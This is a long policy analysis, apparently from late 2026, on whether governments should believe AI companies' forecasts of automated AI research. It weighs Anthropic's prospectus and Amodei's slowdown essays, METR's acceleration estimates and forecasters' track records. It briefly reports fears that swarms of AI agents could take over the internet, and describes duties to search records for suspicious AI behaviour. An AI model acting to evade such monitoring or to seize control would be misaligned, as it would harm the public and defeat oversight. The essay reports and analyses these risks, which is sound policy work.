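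But companies also have a reason to disclose too much. Shareholders who lose money are much more likely to sue over a danger the company hid than one it exaggerated, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. METR had also published its findings five days before the second amendment, so even a board that privately thought the threshold was silly might have found it safer to mention it.

The threshold is an unusual risk to disclose, because many investors would welcome faster progress. If the acceleration never came and the shares fell, buyers might claim that Anthropic had misled them. That makes the announcement better evidence of belief than a press release, but much weaker evidence than turning customers away would be. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wanted to use the news to sell shares would presumably have publicized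 it more, although US rules also limit promotion before an offering.

Outsiders cannot easily check the forecast behind the decision. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from passing them on. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. That is reasonable if the forecasts are as important as the company thinks, but it would also be a convenient excuse for withholding less important ones.

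Anthropic's earlier report on the same subject is harder to explain as hype. In that August risk report, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

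A company inflating its progress to impress investors would have overstated the figure, but Anthropic understated it. The understatement also made Anthropic look further from a threshold that brings extra duties, such as recording critical AI development work and searching the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The August report should therefore make an official more confident that Anthropic's ambition is sincere, and a little less confident that its caution is.

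The S-1 as a whole raises a similar doubt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, drew attention to the filing's warning that AI could end humanity. Mowshowitz, who read the October version, found that Anthropic mentioned this danger only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Recursive self-improvement, by contrast, was the core of the business plan, and Anthropic wrote that it would lose to its rivals without it. If talk of catastrophe sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to put more of it in the prospectus. But if Anthropic thought catastrophe was a serious possibility, it should also have told its new owners so at least as plainly as it told the readers of its essays.

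### The call to slow down

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, which is good evidence that the accusation was sincere. It is weaker evidence of what the executives believe, but it shows that someone who had worked at both labs thought they were serious about self-improving AI.

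A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

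He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). This was the only step Anthropic committed to taking whatever its rivals did. The second, limiting the pace of progress, would need an agreement among companies in democratic countries and help from their governments. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

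Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not, and advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Ten weeks after the essay, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

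Some people would read the essay as sincere because publishing it could hurt the company. A chief executive who is about to sell shares does not usually ask the government to limit his main product, or tell investors that improving it more slowly might be safer. The evaluators could also embarrass the company at a bad moment, and METR's complaint about the August report came two weeks before the sale.

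Others would read Amodei's warning as advertising. Before he discusses the danger, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so investors come away with the message that the product is valuable, that it is improving very fast and that its maker is careful. He also argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that they would lose little by it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but he still objects to letting the industry police itself.

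A slowdown could help a leading company keep its rivals behind, but it could also help a slipping company catch up, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that summer. If Anthropic would gain whether it was ahead or behind, an official can infer very little about its motives from its position in the race.

The timing is suspicious but has other explanations. Anthropic warned about self-improvement in June, three days after confidentially filing its first draft for the share sale, as the Miami Herald noted. However, Amodei had asked the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when no sale was expected. He was also writing in September just after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and before the US midterm elections. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that experts feared the chance to regulate was closing fast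 because of those elections.

The two readings do make different predictions on a few points.

| Where to look | If it was costly candour | If it was advertising | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the share sale | Amodei keeps going and asks for more | He loses interest | He asked for new laws 11 days later |
| Promises that do not depend on rivals | Some of them hurt | They are few and cheap | Anthropic let evaluators in but did not promise to slow down alone |
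| The prospectus | It warns investors as plainly as the essays warn the public | It makes a selling point of the danger | Its warnings about catastrophe were brief |

The first row supports the view that the companies mean what they say. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls for legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also writes that Anthropic has begun to follow these principles voluntarily and has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" in its history.

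But Amodei writes in the same essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Customers sometimes respond in a similar way. A reputation for caution therefore still helps the business after the share sale, so someone who cared only about the business might also have continued the campaign. Amodei presents this advantage as an intended part of the plan, since it pushes other companies to copy the practice.

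The second row is mixed. Someone with Amodei's beliefs could be entirely sincere and still refuse to slow down unilaterally, though an official who thinks the danger is extreme may see that refusal as proof that Anthropic doesn't mean what it says. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the second essay a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a pause would let authoritarian states get there first.

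The third row fits neither reading well. Anthropic may have let its lawyers write a document that sounded like other companies' documents. If so, the document would be weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

An official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic intends to automate its research and that many of its people are worried about the result. It is much less certain that Anthropic means its offer to slow down, or that Altman and Musk mean their support, because agreeing to a slowdown costs nothing until one happens. Suppose a slowdown would cost a lab $10 billion and its chief executive sees a 5% chance that everyone will agree to one. Endorsing the idea then has an expected cost of $500 million, which the lab might easily recover in goodwill. Huang's opposition is hardly more informative, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down.

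A government can make the endorsement more expensive by making a slowdown more likely. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If legislators removed that obstacle and drafted terms, the chance of a real slowdown might rise from 5% to 50%, which would raise the expected cost of saying yes from $500 million to $5 billion. A lab that had only wanted the goodwill would then have a strong reason to find fault with the terms.

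## How accurate have the companies' forecasts been?

Company leaders can believe their own forecasts and still be wrong. An official who accepts that OpenAI means to build an automated AI researcher still has to decide how much weight to give the March 2028 date. The companies' record on earlier dates is some guide.

The companies' leaders rarely give probabilities, which makes their forecasts hard to grade. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The score can't be calculated when Altman says only that something "may" happen. The best anyone can do is treat the remark as a prediction that it will happen and check it at the deadline, which is a little unfair to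 people who hedge.

### What the companies predicted

Forecasts of what AI can do should be graded separately from forecasts of its effects on work and business, because those effects also depend on millions of people changing their habits. Three of the "missed" grades in the table, for Elon Musk's forecast and the forecasts about AI agents and 90% of code, come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks prominent predictions.

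| Kind | Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Capability | Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will match Nobel laureates' intellect in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Capability | Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI will plausibly have an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
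| Capability | Sam Altman | October 2025 | OpenAI will plausibly have a "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Economy | Sam Altman | 2023, as he later recalled | Disruption will quickly follow GPT-4 | None given | Missed, as he admitted in August 2026 |
| Economy | Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Economy | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
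| Economy | Dario Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Between 2026 and 2030 | Open, with no large effect on employment so far |

The companies' best forecasting result is OpenAI's automated research intern, though OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal. Altman had called the goal "plausible" in October 2025 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). By 29 September 2026 he was telling developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). In the post that declared the goal met, OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and that their AI agents were succeeding more often at more complex tasks.

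The claim is believable. In July, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours (Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). OpenAI's definition requires completing some tasks that would take a few days, which is not much longer.

But labs' own measurements have gone wrong before. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR showed this difficulty in a 2025 trial, where experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. OpenAI avoids that problem by counting code and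 experiments, though researchers who run more experiments don't necessarily learn proportionally more.

Amodei's forecast about code shows how the two kinds of claim get mixed up. He said that AI would be *writing* 90% of code. That is a claim about what programmers do, and most of them were not working that way by September 2025. A hostile scorecard, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), says the claim was quietly narrowed to Anthropic after the deadline passed. Even at Anthropic, Favaro and Clark reported only "more than 80%" in May 2026.

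Amodei's forecast was much closer as a prediction of what AI would be *able* to do. Wiblin describes how, within weeks in December 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, programmers who had found AI agents too unreliable to use began leaving them to finish substantial projects. That was about three months after Amodei's deadline and at the end of the year in which Altman had thought agents might join the workforce. Scoring forecasts only as "hit" or "missed" puts one that came true three months late in the same category as one that never will.

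Altman has since admitted he was wrong about the economy. On a podcast released on 23 August 2026, he said that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" (TechSpot, *We've all been too ambitious*). The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he had expected disruption to come quickly after GPT-4 in 2023. He did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought wrong, or by how much.

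He gave two explanations. One was habit, since people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools. The other was that nobody had yet designed the AI equivalent of the iPhone, which he called "mostly a product failure". A labour ministry that accepts the first explanation can expect gradual change, because habits change slowly. One that accepts the second should be ready for a sudden jump, because a company could release a better product next spring.

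The forecast about entry-level jobs matters most to that ministry, but it is nearly impossible to grade. Amodei said AI *could* eliminate half of them within one to five years, so nobody can call him wrong before May 2030. Intelligibberish had already rated the forecast "unlikely" in March 2026, two months before the earliest date he gave.

### How other forecasters did

The companies' record looks poor on its own but better beside other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. The general public also underestimated it, as did AI experts, though the experts did better. Company leaders were almost the only people who expected too much, and only by a little. Todd's rule of thumb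 is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
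| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

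The revenue figures are annualised, which means that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current monthly rate.

Todd expected faster progress on both tests than most of the other forecasters did, but his forecasts were still far too slow. He blames this partly on misreading how scores rise. An increase from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but he now considers it as big a step as an increase from 10% to 20%.

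The idea is easier to follow in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A model that gets 2% right has odds of 1 to 49. If those odds keep doubling, the score rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and 40%, and another five doublings take it to 95%. Scores on FrontierMath have roughly followed this path. The best score was 2% in late 2024, just before OpenAI announced its o3 model. It rose to 41% a year later and 94% nine months after that. The odds doubled about five times in the first year and between four and five times in the next nine months. To anyone watching only the percentages, this progress seemed to come without much warning.

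However, forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median answers were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. On a test of simple computer tasks, it was 60%, and the actual score was 73%. Cybench, a hacking test, was the only one where forecasters fell 20 percentage points short. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was also higher than the one Todd later gave for the end of 2026, so whether his "almost everyone" is right depends on which forecasters are counted.

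But when forecasters are wrong about AI's performance on tests, they tend to underestimate it. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. More recently, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March, Cotra thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains.

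The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

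Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives him a very poor Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". An official who relied on the researchers' forecast instead of Schmidt's would apparently have been wrong by about 28 years.

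Economic forecasts have generally predicted changes sooner than they happened, but revenue is an exception. Companies and consumers paid for AI sooner than superforecasters expected, yet Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on employment or GDP. This is because $100 billion in revenue is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Revenue could double again without showing up clearly in the national accounts.

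Todd has a stake in his conclusion. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, and he writes a newsletter about AGI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. He openly reports his misses, but both of the clear ones in his formal forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, so admitting them supports his case.

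His choice of questions matters more. Todd graded his own forecasts, some from that article and others from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025. He also added comparisons such as revenue and the mathematics survey. Setting formal questions in advance gives some protection against picking favourable ones afterwards. But a panel needs questions with clear answers, so many of them are about test scores, on which AI did very well.

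AI Forecast Ledger chose its forecasts differently and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It collects the "loudest" predictions, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. That one was also about a test: AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42. Loud predictions are usually bold, so the Ledger is likely to find many failures, just as Todd is likely to find many forecasts that were too cautious.

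Altman set the March 2028 goal for OpenAI's automated researcher 29 months ahead. If it takes between one and three times as long as promised, as Todd's rule predicts, the researcher should arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. But Todd's rule is about promises for the next six months, and nobody has shown that it works for longer ones. The last part of the job may also be much harder than the first, in which case even 2033 would be too early.

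### A survey about methods

Critics of the companies often cite a different survey of researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) questioned 475 people for a report published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) used the result to argue that policymakers should not act as if AGI were close.

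The survey question was about a method, not a date. The 76% would include a researcher who expected current methods to fail and a new one to succeed in 2028, but not one who expected scaling to work only by 2060. The title of Salvaggio's article may well have been true of most researchers in early 2025, but this survey can't establish that.

Events since then have somewhat weakened the doubters' case. According to Wiblin, people in the industry were saying in October 2025 that AI could not do serious jobs without a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Two months later, agents became useful without any visible progress on that. As far as Wiblin can tell, companies simply used more data and computing power, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked.

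This may or may not count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025, and the 76% could still be right about AGI. Their doubt is less relevant to an automated researcher. If current methods are not enough for AGI, somebody has to find better ones, and the labs are building AI to help find them.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is much more direct evidence about that search than test scores or revenue. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

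The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's early scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

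METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, which is the central figure, AI's help alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same share would give only 1.3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

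Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company let METR publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, and wants Congress to demand the full report. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions matter most for judging what might stop the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind that.

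The result surprised METR's team, which had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimate, published about six weeks before METR's, was at least 1.5 times. In this case Anthropic was closer to METR's result than the outside experts were, as one would expect, since its staff can see its unreleased models.

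Anthropic was also unsure of its own figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded 2. A faster pace does not by itself make a model dangerous, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

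Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Such a short time is possible if each doubling in the pace of progress takes half as long as the one before, because faster research makes the next improvement come sooner. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 6 months, then 3 months, then a month and a half, and so on. All the later doublings, however many there were, would fit into the 12 months after the first.

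If every doubling took a year instead, the pace would be eight times the original after three years, which would be extraordinary but would leave people some time to react. If each doubling took longer than the last, because experiments need chips that nobody can build quickly, the acceleration would fade. METR measured roughly one doubling, at one company, which is consistent with all three scenarios.

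### When forecasters now expect superhuman AI

Several forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. Before that, even the author who expected automated researchers soonest had given them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

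Others expect much later dates. Ege Erdil gave his in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |
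| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |
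| Experts | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |

These people disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are forecasting different things. AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be worse at divorce law than a good divorce lawyer. The institute's milestone requires AI to outperform people in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where that takes longest. The institute's respondents also answered months before METR published its November assessment of Anthropic.

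An official could reasonably trust forecasters who expect slower progress less than she would have two years ago, since Todd found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated recent progress. Erdil was also wrong about how soon AI would manage software tasks. But forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests may be right about occupations, where forecasters have more often expected change too soon.

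The AI Futures Project has earned some trust. By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its publication in April 2025 would happen after about 27 to 34 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028. However, the AI Futures Project's and Cotra's near dates are less independent than they look, because both rely heavily on evidence from a single lab. If the acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be closer to 1.3 than 2, both would probably have to make their dates later, so their forecasts are not two separate pieces of evidence.

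### From test scores to superintelligence

The companies and the bolder forecasters have predicted progress on tests well because that progress has been steady. People who assumed the trend would continue did better than those who expected it to change. This is useful evidence that the trend will continue for another year or so. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which is well beyond what any current test covers.

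METR's best-known measure is the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Wiblin explains that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since, which is an eightfold increase per year. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of the scale, because METR had not been able to write long enough standard tasks.

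Wiblin gives reasons for caution about the measure. Its tasks are well specified and come from software engineering, where AI is strongest because a computer can check whether code works, which allows a model endless practice. The human experts are new to each task, and someone who knew the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time. Software engineering is also only part of AI research, and it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it.

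Reliability is another difficulty. METR's rule of thumb is that when AI succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If a research project consisted of ten such tasks chosen at random, the chance that at least one was a task AI never completes would be about 98%. A lab could use AI to speed the project up enormously and still need people for a few steps.

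Tests can also make a skill look broader than it is. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos Preview model could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model fully succeeded 72% of the time. Nearly all of those successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%.

Researchers have therefore tried giving AI messier jobs, such as running a simulated vending machine business or managing a real café and shop, with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. AI still struggled with these in mid-2026. Wiblin thinks the cause of the gap between clean and messy work is one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If the gap exists only because companies have put less effort into messy work, it could close quickly. But if AI can't learn such work without quick, reliable feedback, choosing research programmes could remain a human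 job for a long time, because those choices may take years to prove right or wrong.

The companies' forecasts about automated AI research could prove more accurate than their forecasts about office jobs, so their poor record on the economy does not settle the question in the sceptics' favour. Altman blamed habit for much of the delay in the economy, and habit is a much smaller obstacle inside a lab. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to persuade doctors, insurers and regulators, and may need to replace its computers first, whereas an AI lab owns the software, has staff who already work with it all day, and needs almost nobody's permission to use it for research.

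## What it costs to be wrong in either direction

A government deciding whether to prepare for automated AI research needs to consider what preparing would cost and how much it would save, as well as the forecasts.

Officials can make two mistakes. They can prepare for something that never comes, or fail to prepare for something that does. Let *p* be the chance that the companies reach their goal within the period the government is planning for, *C* the cost of preparing, *D* the loss if the country is unprepared, and *a* the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. Preparing pays when

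*p* × *a* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing costs $1 billion and that, if the companies succeed, an unprepared country would lose $50 billion, a fifth of which preparation would prevent. Preparing needlessly would waste $1 billion, while wrongly failing to prepare would cost a net $9 billion, which is the $10 billion in preventable losses minus the $1 billion saved by not preparing. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the companies' chance of success is above 10%, so it can make sense even when they will probably fail.

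The finance ministry's economist put the chance that OpenAI's research plan would succeed at 15% by March 2028 and 38% with no deadline. She would prepare for it to succeed at either probability, although she expects OpenAI to fall short.

Whether preparation is worthwhile depends as much on the share of the loss it would prevent (*a*) as on the probability that the companies succeed (*p*). If it prevented only 2% of the loss, it would break even only if success were certain. Even a minister who is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 has no reason to fund a programme that would not reduce the loss.

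### Waiting for a warning

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but governments can often wait and act later. Waiting is safe only if the warning time is longer than the measure's lead time. The table uses the same figures, with *p* at 20%.

| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never prepares | 0.2 × 50 = $10.0 billion |
| Prepares now | 1 + 0.2 × 40 = $9.0 billion |
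| Waits, and the warning comes in time | 0.2 × (1 + 40) = $8.2 billion |
| Waits, and the warning comes too late | 0.2 × (1 + 50) = $10.2 billion |

Waiting is cheapest when a warning comes in time, because the government spends nothing if the companies fail. It is most expensive when the government starts too late and pays for protection that isn't ready. In many real cases, a late start still prevents some of the loss. Waiting is then better than preparing now as long as the late start prevents more than 12% of the loss, compared with the 20% that a timely start would prevent.

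Officials can't easily predict how much warning they will get. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued that there was "plenty of time" to work out how to make superintelligence safe, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Brookings may still be right about superintelligence, which nobody has built. But if an official had relied on that argument to delay an inspectorate that takes four years to set up, and had changed her mind on the day of OpenAI's announcement, the inspectorate would not be ready until September 2030.

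A British House of Lords committee thought fears of an apocalypse were exaggerated, but it could not rule out catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Someone who agrees with the committee should consider catastrophe unlikely but have little confidence that waiting would bring a warning in time.

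Warnings about particular abilities can be better. In August 2026 IFP estimated that Chinese models, and models that anyone can download, trailed the best American ones by about eight months. So once Anthropic's Mythos had shown what it could do to computer security, defenders could roughly estimate when those models would match it. IFP thought defenders had about four months left. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but not to replace a hospital's computers if the job takes two years.

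Dean Ball, in an interview with 80,000 Hours before he joined OpenAI, argued that waiting would also let officials learn what they were regulating. For example, nobody knew how AI systems would pick up new skills on the job. They might hold far more text in memory, which Ball thought would need little new regulation, or they might change their own internal settings as they worked, which would bring quite different risks. A rule written too early could fit the wrong kind of system.

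Ball made an exception for threats that people already understand well. Governments and companies are replacing today's encryption before anyone has a quantum computer able to break it, because mathematicians know what such a computer could do and cryptographers can design defences. He thought biosecurity and cybersecurity were the areas of AI policy most like this, and that AI governance as a whole was not.

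### When belief itself does harm

The simple rule counts only the money spent on preparing, but a government that believes a false claim can do harm in other ways. It might neglect present problems, shut small firms out with unnecessary licences or pick a quarrel with China. If *H* is the harm done by believing the companies when they are going to fail, preparing pays when

*p* × *a* × *D* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

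If *H* is $2 billion in the first example, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. The economist would now reject a measure useful only if needed by March 2028, because her 15% estimate is below the threshold. She would keep one that would still be useful later, because her estimate for that is 38%.

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was an early statement of this worry. It granted that governments could in theory deal with both present and hypothetical risks, but argued that limited attention, money and political capital often force a choice. One example was the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers that year, which covered only models more powerful than any that then existed. Another was Sam Altman's testimony to Congress, in which he proposed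 licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright.

O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in superintelligence would make extreme measures look reasonable, such as much wider restrictions on selling chips to China. That belief could also move decisions into security forums like the G7, where civil rights groups have little access.

These examples show that the companies influenced the agenda, but not what would have been on it otherwise. To show that superintelligence displaced privacy, O'Shaughnessy would need reason to think Congress would have dealt with privacy if Altman had talked about something else. Part of the technical argument also looks weaker now. O'Shaughnessy took Altman's remark that OpenAI might not start training its next model for "some time" as a sign that progress needed new breakthroughs, but models have improved enormously since.

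*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a more specific way the harm could happen. If a public body defines AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, researchers who study present harms will find it harder to get its grants, and it will not consult the people who know most about those harms. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. This part of *H* seems fairly easy to avoid, because legislators can include both present harms and future catastrophes in the body's remit.

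Ball worried more about harm that is hard to undo. He expected teachers' unions, actors, therapists and others whose jobs AI threatened to try to use any central AI regulator to protect themselves. Protecting some of those jobs might be right, he said, but a government should decide to do so deliberately. He was willing to bet his own money on his forecasts but wary of basing policy on a view of the future that he was only 60 or 70% confident in.

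To raise the threshold from the 10% in the first example to 64%, *H* would have to be $15 billion, or one and a half times what preparation could save. *H* might be that large for a powerful regulator that nobody could later abolish, but that is much less plausible for a reporting rule that expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

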